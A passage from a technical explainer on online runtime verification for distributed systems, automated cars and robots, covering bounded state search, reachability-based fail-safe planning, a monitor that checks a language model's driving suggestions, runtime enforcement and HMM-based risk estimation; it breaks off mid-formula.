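Zhao measured how far a breadth-first search gets in 1 ms on 16 benchmark models of protocols, puzzles and controllers. On a 3 GHz Pentium 4, it averaged 103 steps on a model with 1.5 successors per state, about 10 steps on one with 12, and 2 steps on one with 24. Some of the larger figures overstate what the search covered, because it stores only the states in the current and next layers and can go round a loop repeatedly. One model has only 729 states, all within 17 steps of its initial state, but the search averaged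 265 steps on it. Most of those steps probably led to states it had already checked.

Abstraction goes further than merging by treating similar states as one. If the model records gaps up to 100 m in 1 m cells and both vehicles' speeds up to 40 m/s in 1 m/s cells, it has 100 × 40 × 40 = 160,000 states. A search of any depth then expands at most 160,000 states, even though there are 11.4 million paths at depth 6 alone.

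Pruning skips some successors. In one of Zhao's experiments, the search kept at most two randomly chosen successors of each state, which increased the average depth it reached in 5 ms from 83 to 113 steps. Pruning also removed the guarantee, because a violation may lie beyond a successor the search skipped.

Knowledge of the system can guide the pruning. *CrystalBall* (Yabandeh, Knezevic and colleagues) describes a monitor for distributed systems, in which programs on many computers, or nodes, exchange messages. Many paths in such a system differ only in the order of unrelated events. If ten nodes each have one event pending and no event affects another node, the events can occur in about 3.6 million orders. Merging paths that reach the same state leaves 1,024 states, because each event either has or hasn't happened. CrystalBall's search skips a node's own timer and application events if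 it has already explored them from the same local state of that node, so it tries only ten events in this example.

This rule can make the search miss violations. If two nodes can each appoint themselves leader without exchanging a message, the search tries each appointment separately but never both together. *Partial-order reduction*, an established method, skips redundant orderings of events without losing violations, but Yabandeh and colleagues found in an initial investigation that it took considerably longer.

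Engineers can also do part of the search before deployment. Zhao proposes working backwards from the forbidden states to find every state that can lead to one of them within n steps. A k-step online search for any state in this larger set then covers k + n steps of the future. Besides unrecoverable states, the larger set includes states in which the car can still stop but might not.

Zhao also proposes calculating in advance where the system can be after m steps, so that the search can jump m steps at a time. This works only if the model keeps a permanent record of each violation. Otherwise the search could miss a collision that happens during a jump.

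### Searching while the system moves

Because the system leaves the root state while the search is still running, Zhao restarts the search regularly. The monitored program reports its state at points no more than k steps apart, and each search has a fixed time limit. If the search completes k steps in that time, it has already covered the state that the program will report next. If it is slower, it may find an error only after the error has occurred.

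The reports wait in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the newest report replaces the oldest, so the program never waits for the checker. An old report is of little use for a warning, but dropping it can leave part of the run unchecked. To give a current answer, a monitor can also predict which states the system could be in when the search ends and use them as the first layer of the search.

A new reading also makes some earlier results obsolete. Suppose the search has found a violation on a path where the car keeps accelerating, and the next speed reading shows that it is braking. The car can no longer follow that path, so an alarm based on it would be false. CrystalBall restarts its search whenever it receives new information about the other nodes, but first it replays the paths to violations that it found earlier. Replaying a path of six steps requires checking only six states rather than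 millions. If the path still leads to a violation, CrystalBall can react before the new search finds that violation again.

### CrystalBall on running networks

Each CrystalBall node collects a snapshot of its own state and the states of the nodes it communicates with, and searches forward from that snapshot. In RandTree, one of the programs Yabandeh and colleagues tested, nodes form a tree, and no node may list another as both its child and its sibling. The search found a sequence of events that breaks this rule. A node loses power, restarts and rejoins the tree directly under the root. Its former parent, which has not detected the restart, adds it as a sibling but still lists it as a child.

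The network had already taken 13 steps to reach the state from which CrystalBall predicted this error. An exhaustive search from the initial state ran for 17 hours without finding the error, reaching a depth of 12 steps with five nodes and one step with 100. CrystalBall found 13 new bugs in RandTree and two other programs, although developers had already debugged RandTree and one of the others by hand and with model checking.

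CrystalBall can also prevent a predicted error. If a message would lead to a violation, the node blocks it, usually by breaking the connection to the sender, which these programs must already be able to handle. Before blocking a message, the node searches again to check that doing so is safe. As a last resort, it runs each event in a copy of the program and cancels the event if the result violates the specification.

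In a 1.4-hour test with 25 nodes, RandTree passed through 121 inconsistent states without CrystalBall and none with it. CrystalBall changed 415 of 14,956 actions (2.8%) and had no clear effect on how long nodes took to join the tree.

A test on Paxos, a protocol by which computers agree on a single value, shows how search time affects the result. Yabandeh and colleagues planted two bugs and ran 100 trials of each, with a random pause of up to 20 s between the two rounds of messages that caused the error. The search took 3.3 s to predict the error. Blocking messages based on these predictions prevented it in 74% of trials for one bug and 89% for the other, and the last-resort check prevented it in another 25% and 7%. The error still occurred in the remaining 1% and 4% because incomplete snapshots gave the search the wrong starting state.

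CrystalBall needs less than 1 MB of memory for a search seven or eight steps deep, but in the RandTree test it took snapshots every 10 s, and each search ran for about 10 s. These delays are acceptable in a network whose structure changes slowly, but a car at 20 m/s would travel about 200 m during one search.

### Choosing actions for cars and robots

FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* applies the method to automated driving (AD), using a highway problem set for the ABZ 2025 conference. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, ranks the car's possible actions, such as speeding up or changing lanes. A *safety shield* checks them before the car acts:

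1. It updates its model with the observed state of the car and the surrounding vehicles.
2. It takes the highest-ranked action and searches for a path on which the time to collision with any vehicle falls below 2 s. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed.
3. If it finds such a path, it tries the next action on the list. Otherwise it passes the action to the car.

If every action fails the check, the car needs a fallback.

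FOMAAD keeps the search short by limiting its depth to the time until the next check. A search for collisions over such a short time would miss most unrecoverable states, so the 2 s margin has to cover them. For a car moving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle, a time to collision of 2 s means a gap of 2v. This is more than the braking distance of v²/16 at speeds below 32 m/s (115 km/h). On a wet road that limits braking to 5 m/s², the margin is sufficient only below 20 m/s.

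FOMAAD tested the shield with several trained controllers on simulated one-lane and three-lane highways. It reports that the shield prevented collisions and slightly reduced driving efficiency.

In *Simulation and Model Checking for Close to Real-time Overtaking Planning* (2021), Pagojus, Miller and colleagues in Glasgow used the search to find actions rather than to reject them. They had the model checker Spin test the claim that a car never completes an overtaking manoeuvre. Any path that disproves the claim is a plan for overtaking without a collision. In simulation, the car drove at least 40 km and overtook 214 vehicles on average before it crashed, usually because of inaccurate sensor readings.

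Checking the model took about 20 ms, but compiling it took about 3 s, according to *Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2023). A car moving at 20 m/s travels 60 m while the model compiles. The later project therefore used a small, purpose-built checker on board a wheeled robot. The structure of the checker's model is fixed, so only the obstacle information has to change.

The robot looks for obstacles in its path about every 200 ms. When it detects one, it uses its laser scanner to work out which states in the model are free of obstacles, then searches depth first for a plan of one to three steps. In a cul-de-sac, it can plan two turns in a row and drive back out, whereas a robot that plans only one step might turn into a corner and get stuck. Chandler (2025), in *Model Checking for Trustworthy Reasoning in Autonomous Driving*, extended the approach to robots that have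 to reach a goal, and concluded that it can run in real time on a low-powered robot.

### Coarse models and missing transitions

A coarse abstraction can produce false alarms. Suppose the car's model records the gap only in 10 m cells, and each step lasts 0.1 s. At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 m per step. A car with a gap of 51 m can therefore move from the 50–60 m cell to the 40–50 m cell in one step, and a car with a gap of 41 m can move from the 40–50 m cell to the 30–40 m cell. The model has to allow both transitions, so the search can chain them, even though no car can go from 51 m to 41 m in one step.

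In this model, the car can cross a whole cell in every step, a speed of 100 m/s. From a gap of 60 m, it can hit the obstacle after 0.7 s, whereas the real car would need more than 2.6 s even at full acceleration. The monitor can avoid this false alarm by recalculating the path with exact gaps and speeds. If the path is impossible, the monitor has to continue the search, because another path may be possible.

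Pagojus and colleagues matched their grid to the step length, so that each square is as long as the distance the car covers in one step at its default speed. All other vehicles in the model also move exactly one square per step. Because the model has no transition for a faster oncoming car, the search can miss a collision. Suppose an overtaking manoeuvre takes six steps and leaves one free square between the car and an oncoming one. If the oncoming car is 20% faster than the model assumes, it covers 7.2 squares instead of six, and the cars collide on a path that the search found to be safe.

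The five-acceleration model also leaves out transitions that a real car can make, such as braking at 7 m/s². With a stationary obstacle, this does not matter because the model includes full acceleration, which produces both the smallest gap and the highest speed. If the car can steer or the obstacle can move, the most dangerous behaviour may lie between the listed values, and a discrete search would miss it.

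## Computing every state a continuous system can reach

*Reachability analysis* covers the car's entire range of accelerations instead of a short list, because it moves whole sets of states forward in time. The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the system could be in at that time. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, use a definition that amounts to

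R(t) = { x(t; x₀, u) : x₀ is in X₀, and u stays in U at every moment up to t }.

Here X₀ is the set of possible current states, U is the set of allowed inputs, such as accelerations, and x(t; x₀, u) is the state that the model reaches at time t from x₀ under the inputs u. If R(t) contains no unsafe state, the model cannot reach one at time t from any state in X₀ under any allowed inputs.

Computing R(t) exactly is usually impossible. For models that combine discrete modes with continuous motion, the problem is *undecidable*, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether the system can reach a given state. Monitors therefore compute an over-approximation of R(t).

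### One step of the computation

The monitor repeats a short cycle until it reaches its horizon:

1. Start from the set of states that fit the latest sensor readings.
2. Push this set through a linear approximation of the model for one time step, allowing every input and disturbance within the model's limits.
3. Enlarge the result by the greatest error the approximation could have made.
4. Check whether the enlarged set overlaps the unsafe states, and report a possible violation if it does.
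5. Otherwise, use the enlarged set as the start of the next step.

Computing every reachable state is the prediction step of set-based estimation without new readings, and zonotopes suit it for the same reasons. For the car 60 m from the obstacle, the smallest possible gap after t seconds is 59.5 − 20.5t − t² metres and the highest possible speed is 20.5 + 2t m/s.

| Time ahead | Possible gap | Possible speed | Braking distance at highest speed |
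|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 57.4 to 58.6 m | 18.7 to 20.7 m/s | 26.8 m |
| 1 s | 38.0 to 45.0 m | 11.5 to 22.5 m/s | 31.6 m |
| 2 s | 14.5 to 37.5 m | 3.5 to 24.5 m/s | 37.5 m |

After 1 s, the car can stop with more than 6 m to spare even in the worst case. After 2 s, it might need 37.5 m to stop and have only 14.5 m left. Full acceleration produces both the smallest gap and the highest speed, so the car could actually reach this state. Braking is sure to work only if it starts within about 1.2 s.

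Gruber and Althoff compute a set of reachable states for each interval between time steps, as well as for each step. The car's set for the first 0.1 s contains every gap from 57.44 to 60.5 m, so the check also covers the moments between runs of the monitor.

### The error of linearisation

The car's gap and speed obey linear equations, so the monitor can calculate these ranges without approximating. Steering makes the equations nonlinear. A car travelling at 20 m/s at an angle θ to its lane drifts sideways at 20 sin θ m/s. A linear model can replace sin θ with θ, measured in radians. For angles up to 0.3 radians, or about 17°, this changes the sideways speed by at most 0.09 m/s, which shifts the car's calculated position by at most 9 mm in 0.1 s. The monitor widens the set by 9 mm on each side to cover this error.

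This bound is valid only if the angle stays within 0.3 radians during the step, but the range of angles is part of what the monitor is computing. The monitor can guess an error bound, compute the set enlarged to allow for that error, and check that the error anywhere in the enlarged set stays below the guess. If it doesn't, the monitor tries a larger guess or splits the set into smaller ones.

The monitor in *Online Monitoring for Safe Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2019) simulates the vehicle from a few possible starting states rather than using linearisation, and adds a margin around each simulated path. The margin comes from a *sensitivity function*, which bounds how far apart two runs can drift if they start from different states. For example, two cars that start 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s apart and accelerate identically are at most 2 m apart after 3 s.

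Du and colleagues tested their monitor on a small electric car that shared an indoor test area with a pedestrian. The monitor predicted the pedestrian's path and braked if the car's reachable set overlapped it. Computing the set took 0.096 s for a horizon of 3 s and 0.163 s for 5 s. In replayed runs, however, the sets contained the car at only 92% to 99% of the time steps, depending on the horizon and on how much measurement error the monitor allowed for. A true over-approximation would have contained it every time. The set can be too small because the monitor learns its sensitivity function from sampled runs, because it uses a simplified vehicle model, or because the set of starting states leaves out the car's true state. The tests covered only situations in which the monitor predicted the pedestrian's path correctly.

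### Why one step ahead can be enough

The table shows that the car could be past the point of recovery within 2 s, but the monitor doesn't need to raise an alarm yet because it runs every 0.1 s and can intervene long before then. It only has to prove that full braking will still work at the next run. After 0.1 s, the gap is at least 57.4 m and the car needs at most 26.8 m to stop, so the car can continue.

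A proof by induction shows that this check is enough:

- At the start, the car can stop in time.
- At each run, the monitor checks whether the car could still stop if it started braking at the next run, whatever it does until then.
- If the check succeeds, the car may do anything its model allows for 0.1 s.
- If the check fails, the car brakes immediately. The check at the previous run has already proved that this will work.

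Suppose the car holds its speed and the sensors happen to be exact. At a gap of 30 m, the check passes with 0.7 m to spare. At 28 m it fails, and the car brakes and stops 3 m short of the obstacle. If the brakes take 0.3 s to respond, the monitor has to predict 0.4 s ahead, and the check fails at any reading below about 37 m. A monitor that required the car to stay recoverable for the next 2 s, whatever the car did, would brake at any reading below 83 m.

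### Testing a planned trajectory in traffic

In traffic, braking is not always the best fallback, and the obstacles move. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, apply the same induction to a car that always has a complete *fail-safe trajectory* ready, which ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, describe the cycle:

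1. The monitor predicts the *occupancy* of every other road user, which is the set of all positions it could occupy during each short interval.
2. The car's planner proposes a trajectory. It usually assumes that other road users will do the most likely thing, such as keeping their speed.
3. The monitor keeps the first part of this trajectory and attaches a fail-safe trajectory to it.
4. It computes all the positions the car itself could occupy along the combined path, allowing for sensor noise and imperfect steering.
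5. If these positions never overlap the occupancy of another road user in the same interval, the car may follow the path. If they do, the car continues on the path that the monitor verified in the previous cycle, including its fail-safe ending.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how the planner works. Pek and colleagues argue that developers could therefore change the planner, or base it on machine learning, without having to certify it again.

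Pek and Althoff attach the fail-safe trajectory at the last moment when the car is still sure to have an escape, so that the monitor interferes as late as possible. If the car in the example plans to hold 20 m/s, that moment comes after 1.75 s. The monitor first checks whether braking alone will avoid a collision and otherwise plans a swerve into the next lane. Swerving takes less distance than braking only at higher speeds. By their formula, moving 3.5 m sideways at 8 m/s² takes 0.94 s, ignoring steering delay. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 18.7 m in that time but needs 25 m to stop. At 10 m/s, swerving takes 9.4 m and stopping only 6.25 m.

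To find the trajectory quickly, the monitor plans the forward motion and then the sideways motion. Each step is a *convex* optimisation problem, meaning that any solution that cannot be improved by small changes is the best overall.

According to Du and colleagues, Althoff and Dolan used linearised vehicle dynamics to show in 2014 that online verification was feasible for automatic lane changes on a Cadillac SRX. Pek and colleagues tested their later design in two scenarios. In the first, a car travelling at 23 m/s on a highway had to be ready for another vehicle to cut in, and the monitor planned an escape onto the shoulder. One cycle took 16 ms for a horizon of 4 s. In the second, a pedestrian crossed on a red light 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 13.8 m/s. The car avoided a collision, and one cycle took 14 ms for a horizon of 5 s.

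The pedestrian test assumed that people accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². At that rate, someone walking at 1.4 m/s would need 2.7 s to reach a jogging speed of 3 m/s. A real pedestrian who breaks into a run could leave the predicted occupancy, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

Pek and Althoff also tested their monitor in a BMW 7-series, sometimes with random intended steering and acceleration. They concluded from these tests and from recorded city traffic that the method could greatly reduce accidents without making the car drive too cautiously.

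### Keeping the sets small

The main objection to worst-case sets is that they grow until every plan looks unsafe. In the car example, the range of possible gaps after t seconds is 1 + t + 5t² metres wide, which is 7 m after 1 s and 23 m after 2 s. Other road users are harder to bound because they can also move sideways. A vehicle that can accelerate at 8 m/s² in any direction can be 4 m from its expected position after 1 s and 16 m after 2 s, which is more than the width of four motorway lanes. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that the sets can block the whole road over long horizons.

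Short horizons avoid much of this growth. The planner can still look far ahead, but the monitor verifies only the fail-safe trajectory and the first part of the plan. A manoeuvre that could fail 4 s from now may be provably safe by the time the car reaches that point, because new readings will have ruled out most of what the other vehicles might have done.

The horizon cannot be arbitrarily short, however, because the fail-safe trajectory has to reach a safe state. Even under full braking, a car travelling at 35 m/s takes 4.4 s to stop. Pek and Althoff therefore also accept trajectories that end with the car still moving, as long as it is far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if that vehicle brakes. If the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car, the required gap is

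v²/(2a) − w²/(2b) + vδ,

where v and w are the speeds of the car and the vehicle ahead, a and b are their maximum decelerations, and δ is the car's reaction time. If both travel at 35 m/s with equally good brakes, the first two terms cancel, and a reaction time of 0.3 s requires a gap of only 10.5 m.

Assuming that road users obey traffic rules shrinks the sets further. Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles do not reverse in their lane, accelerate beyond a maximum speed or move into a lane with oncoming traffic. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the monitor drops that assumption for that road user.

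Refining the reachable set helps when it is larger than necessary. Gruber and Althoff use three models of each road user, in order of increasing computation. The simplest limits speed but not acceleration, so the reachable positions form a circle. The next also limits acceleration, and the most detailed assumes that the road user follows its lane. Each model's set contains every position the road user can reach under the assumptions, so the overlap of the sets does too.

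This allows *anytime verification*, in which the monitor computes a coarse, cautious answer first and improves it while time remains. A vehicle with a maximum speed of 14 m/s can travel at most 24 m in 1.7 s. If it is 40 m from the car's path, a circle of that radius rules out a collision. The monitor uses the other models only if the circle overlaps the path. If time runs out before the monitor has ruled out a collision, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has, so an interruption can cause unnecessary braking but can't cause the monitor to miss a possible collision.

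The monitor also reuses its old predictions. A set computed 0.1 s ago for an interval is still valid because new readings can only rule out possibilities. Only the interval at the far end of the horizon needs a new set, unless a road user has broken a rule and made the old predictions invalid.

Gruber and Althoff tested this with a horizon of 1.7 s. At an intersection with three other vehicles, verification took 12 ms, 7.9 times faster than computing every model for every interval. For a lane change on a motorway with two other vehicles, it took 3 ms, 47.4 times faster. The speedup was smaller at the intersection mainly because one vehicle required all three models. Gruber and Althoff stopped each run as soon as the monitor had verified the plan, so these times leave out the refinement that would follow in normal operation.

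Refining an over-approximation removes only unreachable states. If the other vehicle could in fact reach the car's path, a monitor would reject the plan even with an exact calculation. It could accept the plan only by using a shorter time horizon or stronger assumptions about what others will do.

### What legal safety leaves out

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) defines a car as having *legal safety* if it cannot cause any traffic rule violations. This is weaker than a guarantee against collisions. Pek and Althoff note that their car can still be hit if another driver cuts it off or rear-ends it. They see it as an advantage that one could then prove someone else broke the rules.

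The fail-safe planner ignores vehicles behind the car when the car stays in its lane, because the law requires those vehicles to keep their distance. The planner therefore treats an emergency stop in front of a tailgater as safe, even if the stop causes a crash that gentler braking would have prevented.

Dropping an assumption after a violation helps only if there is still time to react. For example, the monitor's earlier predictions excluded an oncoming car crossing the centre line, so if one suddenly does, the fail-safe trajectory already prepared may lead into its path. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view.

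Pek and Althoff criticise Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, another formal model of safe driving, for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules. Their own method makes a similar assumption, although it adapts to violations once it detects them. Some such assumption is hard to avoid, because an oncoming driver on a two-lane road can always swerve too late for anyone to react. A monitor that guarded against this would have to keep the car off the road whenever there was oncoming traffic.

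### Checking the decisions of a language model

Lin and colleagues use reachability analysis to check driving decisions made by a large language model, which come with no guarantees of their own. Their system, SANDRA, describes the traffic situation to the model in words, and the model returns a ranked list of up to three actions. Each action combines a speed choice with a lane choice, such as slowing down and staying in lane.

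SANDRA translates each action into a formula. Slowing down, for example, means the acceleration stays below −0.2 m/s² throughout the horizon. SANDRA then computes every state the car could reach while carrying out the action and avoiding the other vehicles. If this set becomes empty, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and SANDRA tries the next one. If every action fails or the language model doesn't answer in time, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory.

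Over-approximating the reachable set makes a monitor more cautious when it searches for possible collisions, but it can make SANDRA less cautious, because SANDRA searches for a safe way to carry out an action. SANDRA computes its over-approximations with a simplified model that treats the car as a point with limited acceleration, so the set may contain only states that the real car cannot reach. An action can therefore pass when no safe trajectory exists, although an empty set does prove that the action is unsafe. The guarantee depends on the fail-safe trajectory, which the system computes in parallel.

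In one city scenario, the user asked the car to drive faster. GPT-4o suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, moving there at constant speed, or slowing down in the current lane. SANDRA rejected the first two because they would lead to a collision, and accepted the third. When Lin and colleagues also required the car to obey three traffic rules, the third action failed too. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids, so the car switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

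In 800 recorded city scenarios, at least one of the three suggestions passed the check in 99.8% of cases on average. This test used the paths that the other vehicles actually took, so it doesn't show how often a suggestion would be safe against everything they could have done. The check took 0.033 s on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 s to answer and a small model running locally took 0.67 s. Checking all 12 possible actions was also faster than waiting for a language model's answer. The system therefore doesn't need the language model to find a safe action, though the model is useful for choosing among safe ones.

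Lin and colleagues also compared SANDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in a highway simulation. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes. Each figure comes from 30 runs of up to 6 s, and the distances include only runs without a collision.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with a fail-safe action | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
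| DiLu | 53.3% | – | 94.8 m |
| SANDRA, most likely behaviour of others | 73.3% | 6.8% | 93.7 m |
| SANDRA, most likely behaviour and traffic rules | 96.7% | 25.0% | 68.4 m |
| SANDRA, all possible behaviour | 100% | 7.4% | 88.6 m |
| SANDRA, all possible behaviour and traffic rules | 100% | 26.9% | 70.1 m |

Allowing for everything the other vehicles could do eliminated the collisions and shortened the average distance by only about 5%, which is evidence against the objection that worst-case sets stop a car from making progress. The short horizon probably helped, since SANDRA used 1.6 s with worst-case sets, compared with 3 s with the most likely behaviour.

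Requiring the car itself to obey the traffic rules reduced performance much more. It more than tripled the share of fail-safe actions and cut the distance by about a fifth, partly because the simulation often starts the car too close to the vehicle ahead, so the car must first brake to restore a legal gap.

With worst-case sets, SANDRA also had no collisions in the other two settings, for a total of 90 runs without the rules and 90 with them. But each setting used only ten different starting situations, and the simulated drivers followed a standard model of how people keep their distance, so the runs did not test the worst behaviour that the sets allow for.

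### Correcting commands between sensor readings

A monitor can also change individual commands instead of handing control to a fallback. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues place an *enforcer* between a controller and the machine it controls. The enforcer can delay or drop commands, or insert its own.

The specification is a hybrid automaton, a model with several modes and equations for the continuous motion in each. Each mode has an *invariant*, a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode, and each switch between modes has a *guard*, a condition that must hold when the switch occurs. The enforcer calculates how the current state will evolve until the next reading. If an invariant is about to fail, the enforcer switches the system to another mode first.

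Sarwar and colleagues simulated a cruise control system with a faulty controller. The car starts at 10 m/s, 95 m behind a vehicle travelling at a constant 13.9 m/s, and must stay more than 10 m away from it. The controller sends one command per second, and without the enforcer its commands bring the car closer than 10 m. The enforcer intervened four times:

- At 1 s, the controller told the car to accelerate. The specification allows this only at gaps above 100 m, so the enforcer held the command back until 1.29 s.
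- At 5.22 s, the gap fell below 100 m again, and the enforcer inserted a command to hold the current speed.
- At 9 s, it dropped another command to accelerate.
- At 10.67 s, the gap fell to 70 m, and it inserted a command to slow down.

After 15 s, the gap was still 55.6 m. An enforcer that can act only once per second could not have inserted the commands at 5.22 s and 10.67 s. The average response time was 4.67 ms per command.

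This was a single simulated run with exact sensor readings, so the enforcer only had to follow one state forward instead of a set of states. Sarwar and colleagues leave noisy sensors to future work. At 5.22 s the car was closing in at about 5.5 m/s, so an error of 0.5 m in the measured gap would have shifted the intervention by about 0.09 s. That shift makes little difference at a gap of 100 m, but it could matter if the limit were close to the braking distance.

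The method also requires that in every state the specification allows, at least one command leads to another allowed state. A specification that forbids only collisions doesn't meet this condition, because it still allows states in which a collision has become unavoidable. Engineers therefore have to exclude those states when they write the invariants. The method is limited to classes of hybrid automata for which reachability is decidable, which rules out many models with nonlinear motion.

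## Estimating the probability of an unsafe state

Worst-case reachable sets include every behaviour the model allows, however unlikely. If the model contains probabilities, a monitor can instead estimate how likely a violation is within the horizon. This requires the probability that the system is in each state now and the probability of a violation from each state.

### Hidden Markov models and the forward filter

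The usual model is a *hidden Markov model* (HMM). It has a finite set of states and a set of possible readings. It specifies the probability of starting in each state, the probability P(s, s′) of moving from state s to state s′ in one step, and the probability O(s, z) of reading z in state s. The states are called hidden because the monitor receives only the readings. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current one.

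The *forward filter* keeps a *belief* b, which gives the probability of each state. It updates the belief in two steps whenever a reading z arrives:

1. Predict. The probability of being in s′ before the reading is the sum of b(s) × P(s, s′) over all states s.
2. Correct. Multiply the result for each s′ by O(s′, z), then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

These steps correspond to the prediction and intersection of set-based estimation. A total of zero in the second step indicates an inconsistent reading.

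The risk of the trace is then the sum of b(s) × r(s) over all states, where r(s) is the probability of a violation within the next h steps from s. Engineers can calculate r before deployment because it doesn't depend on the readings. With no steps left, r is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for any other. With k steps left, r for a safe state is the average of its successors' r with k − 1 steps left, weighted by the probability of moving to each one.

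### Two odd readings

Suppose the car's brake line can leak. A leak is present at the start with probability 0.01, begins with probability 0.01 in each step, and never stops once it has begun. The brake pressure sensor sometimes gives an odd reading even without a leak.

| | No leak | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an odd reading | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Probability of a collision within the horizon | 0.001 | 0.5 |

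After one step, the predicted probability of a leak is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. If the reading is odd, the corrected probability is

(0.0199 × 0.6) / (0.0199 × 0.6 + 0.9801 × 0.05) = 0.196,

and the risk is 0.196 × 0.5 + 0.804 × 0.001, or about 0.10. A second odd reading raises the probability of a leak to 0.755 and the risk to about 0.38. If the third reading is normal, the risk falls to 0.28. During a long run of normal readings it settles at about 0.005.

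Leaks are rare, so after the first odd reading the car still probably has no leak, even though an odd reading is 12 times as likely with a leak as without one. A monitor that kept only the most likely state would therefore report a risk of 0.001 instead of 0.10. Skurka and colleagues criticise an earlier tool, Prevent, for relying on a single most likely state. Babaee, whose thesis describes Prevent, calculates the probabilities of future violations in advance and stores them in a table for the monitor to look up.

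A monitor can also replace the filter with a small automaton that changes state as readings arrive. In *Learning Verified Monitors for Hidden Markov Models* (2025), van der Maas and Junges check such automata against a known HMM, for example to test whether one is correct for a risk threshold of 0.25.

### Rules about order, and missing readings

If the specification restricts the order of events, the monitor also has to estimate whether the system has already broken it. Estimating this separately from the state of the machine can be badly wrong, because the two separate probabilities don't determine the probability of both. For example, if a leak and a past violation each have probability 0.5, the probability of both can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Wilcox (2010), in *Runtime Verification for Stochastic Systems*, solves this by pairing each state of the machine with each stage of the specification's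 automaton and running the filter on the pairs. The monitor calculates the probability that the system has satisfied the specification so far, which accounts for possible violations that the sensors did not show directly. Wilcox tested it on a model of an actuator in a lane-keeping system.

Readings can also be missing. Some software monitors switch off briefly to save computing time, which leaves gaps in the trace. Bartocci and Grosu (2013) explain in *Monitoring with uncertainty* that the filter can bridge a gap by using the model alone to predict what happened. The number of missing events is usually uncertain, so each gap needs a probability distribution over its possible lengths. In their measurements, the overhead of the repeated matrix multiplications was often more than ten times that of monitoring the events themselves.

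A table of precomputed beliefs removes most of this computation. To keep the table finite, the monitor reuses an existing entry if a new belief is close enough to it. Higher accuracy then takes more memory rather than more time.

### Choices without a known probability

An HMM requires a probability for everything that can happen. The designer may not have one for a human decision, such as whether the driver of the maintenance vehicle will cross the runway. Junges and colleagues therefore use a *Markov decision process*, which combines random events with choices that have no assigned probability. The monitor considers every possible way of making those choices and reports the highest resulting risk.

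Suppose a leak starts with probability 0.01 per step on a smooth road and 0.05 on a rough one, and the monitor can't detect which road the car is on. After one odd reading, the risk is 0.10 if the road was smooth and 0.22 if it was rough. The monitor reports the higher value, 0.22, rather than the average, because the model gives no reason to treat the two roads as equally likely.

A forward filter must now keep a set of beliefs instead of a single belief. In the leak example, it only needs to keep the lowest and highest probability of a leak, because all the others lie between them. With more states, the beliefs form a shape in several dimensions, and the filter has to keep every corner of that shape.

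The number of corners can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Junges and colleagues prove this with an example that resembles a vehicle in one of n equally likely hangars. The vehicle stands at the front or the back of the hangar, depending on a choice with no known probability. That choice can differ from hangar to hangar, which gives 2ⁿ combinations, each with its own belief. The model has 2n + 1 states, so a model with 41 states can require more than a million beliefs.

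Junges and colleagues prove that in some models, any belief can become the riskiest after certain further readings, so discarding the less risky ones is not safe. Rounding small probabilities to zero can cause an arbitrarily large error in the estimated risk. If the filter removes an unlikely state and the next reading is possible only from that state, the filter assigns that reading a probability of zero.

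### Unrolling the model along the trace

Junges and colleagues avoid the explosion by looking for the riskiest choices directly, without listing the beliefs they lead to. After each reading, their algorithm builds a new model:

1. Make one copy of every state for each reading in the trace, so that a path through the copies records both the state and the time.
2. From each state in the last copy, add a transition to "violation" with probability r(s) and one to "safe" with probability 1 − r(s).
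3. If a state contradicts the reading at its position in the trace, send the path back to the start.
4. Find the choices that maximise the probability of eventually reaching "violation".

The third step makes the result conditional on the trace. Suppose that, for some fixed set of choices, a path matches all the readings with probability m, and both matches them and ends in "violation" with probability v. Each failed attempt starts again, so the total probability of a violation is

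v + (1 − m)v + (1 − m)²v + … = v/m,

which is the probability of a violation given the readings. For one odd reading in the HMM with the leak, m is 0.0609 and v is 0.0060, and v/m is again about 0.10.

The new model has roughly as many states as the old one times the number of readings. The last step is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. The solver chooses an action for each state in each copy, without listing the exponentially many combinations. But the model grows with the trace, whereas an ordinary HMM filter stores only one number per state, however long the trace is.

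Junges and colleagues compared both methods on 50 simulated traces per model, with a limit of 1 s per reading. On a version of the airport example with 20,910 states, both methods completed all 500 readings of every trace. When the accuracy of the aircraft's sensor could also change at random, the filter failed on all 50 traces before the 100th reading. Unrolling reached the 100th reading on all 50 and took 0.09 s on average to process it.

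The number of states in a model was a poor predictor of difficulty. The filter completed every trace on a robot model with 377,101 states, but only one trace on another with 2,161 states. The number of states that fit the same trace matters more. In the smaller model, the monitor can detect the other robot only at close range, so that robot's position is often unknown.

### Learning the probabilities as intervals

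Both methods need a model with correct probabilities. Skurka and colleagues learn these probabilities from recorded or simulated runs and store each as a range, which gives an *interval hidden Markov model*. Learning the model requires knowing the states and possible transitions in advance, and having training runs that show the true states as well as the readings.

Each interval starts wide and carries a *strength*, which works like a number of earlier observations. If the system visits a state N times and then makes a particular transition k times, the new lower bound is

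(strength × old lower bound + k) / (strength + N),

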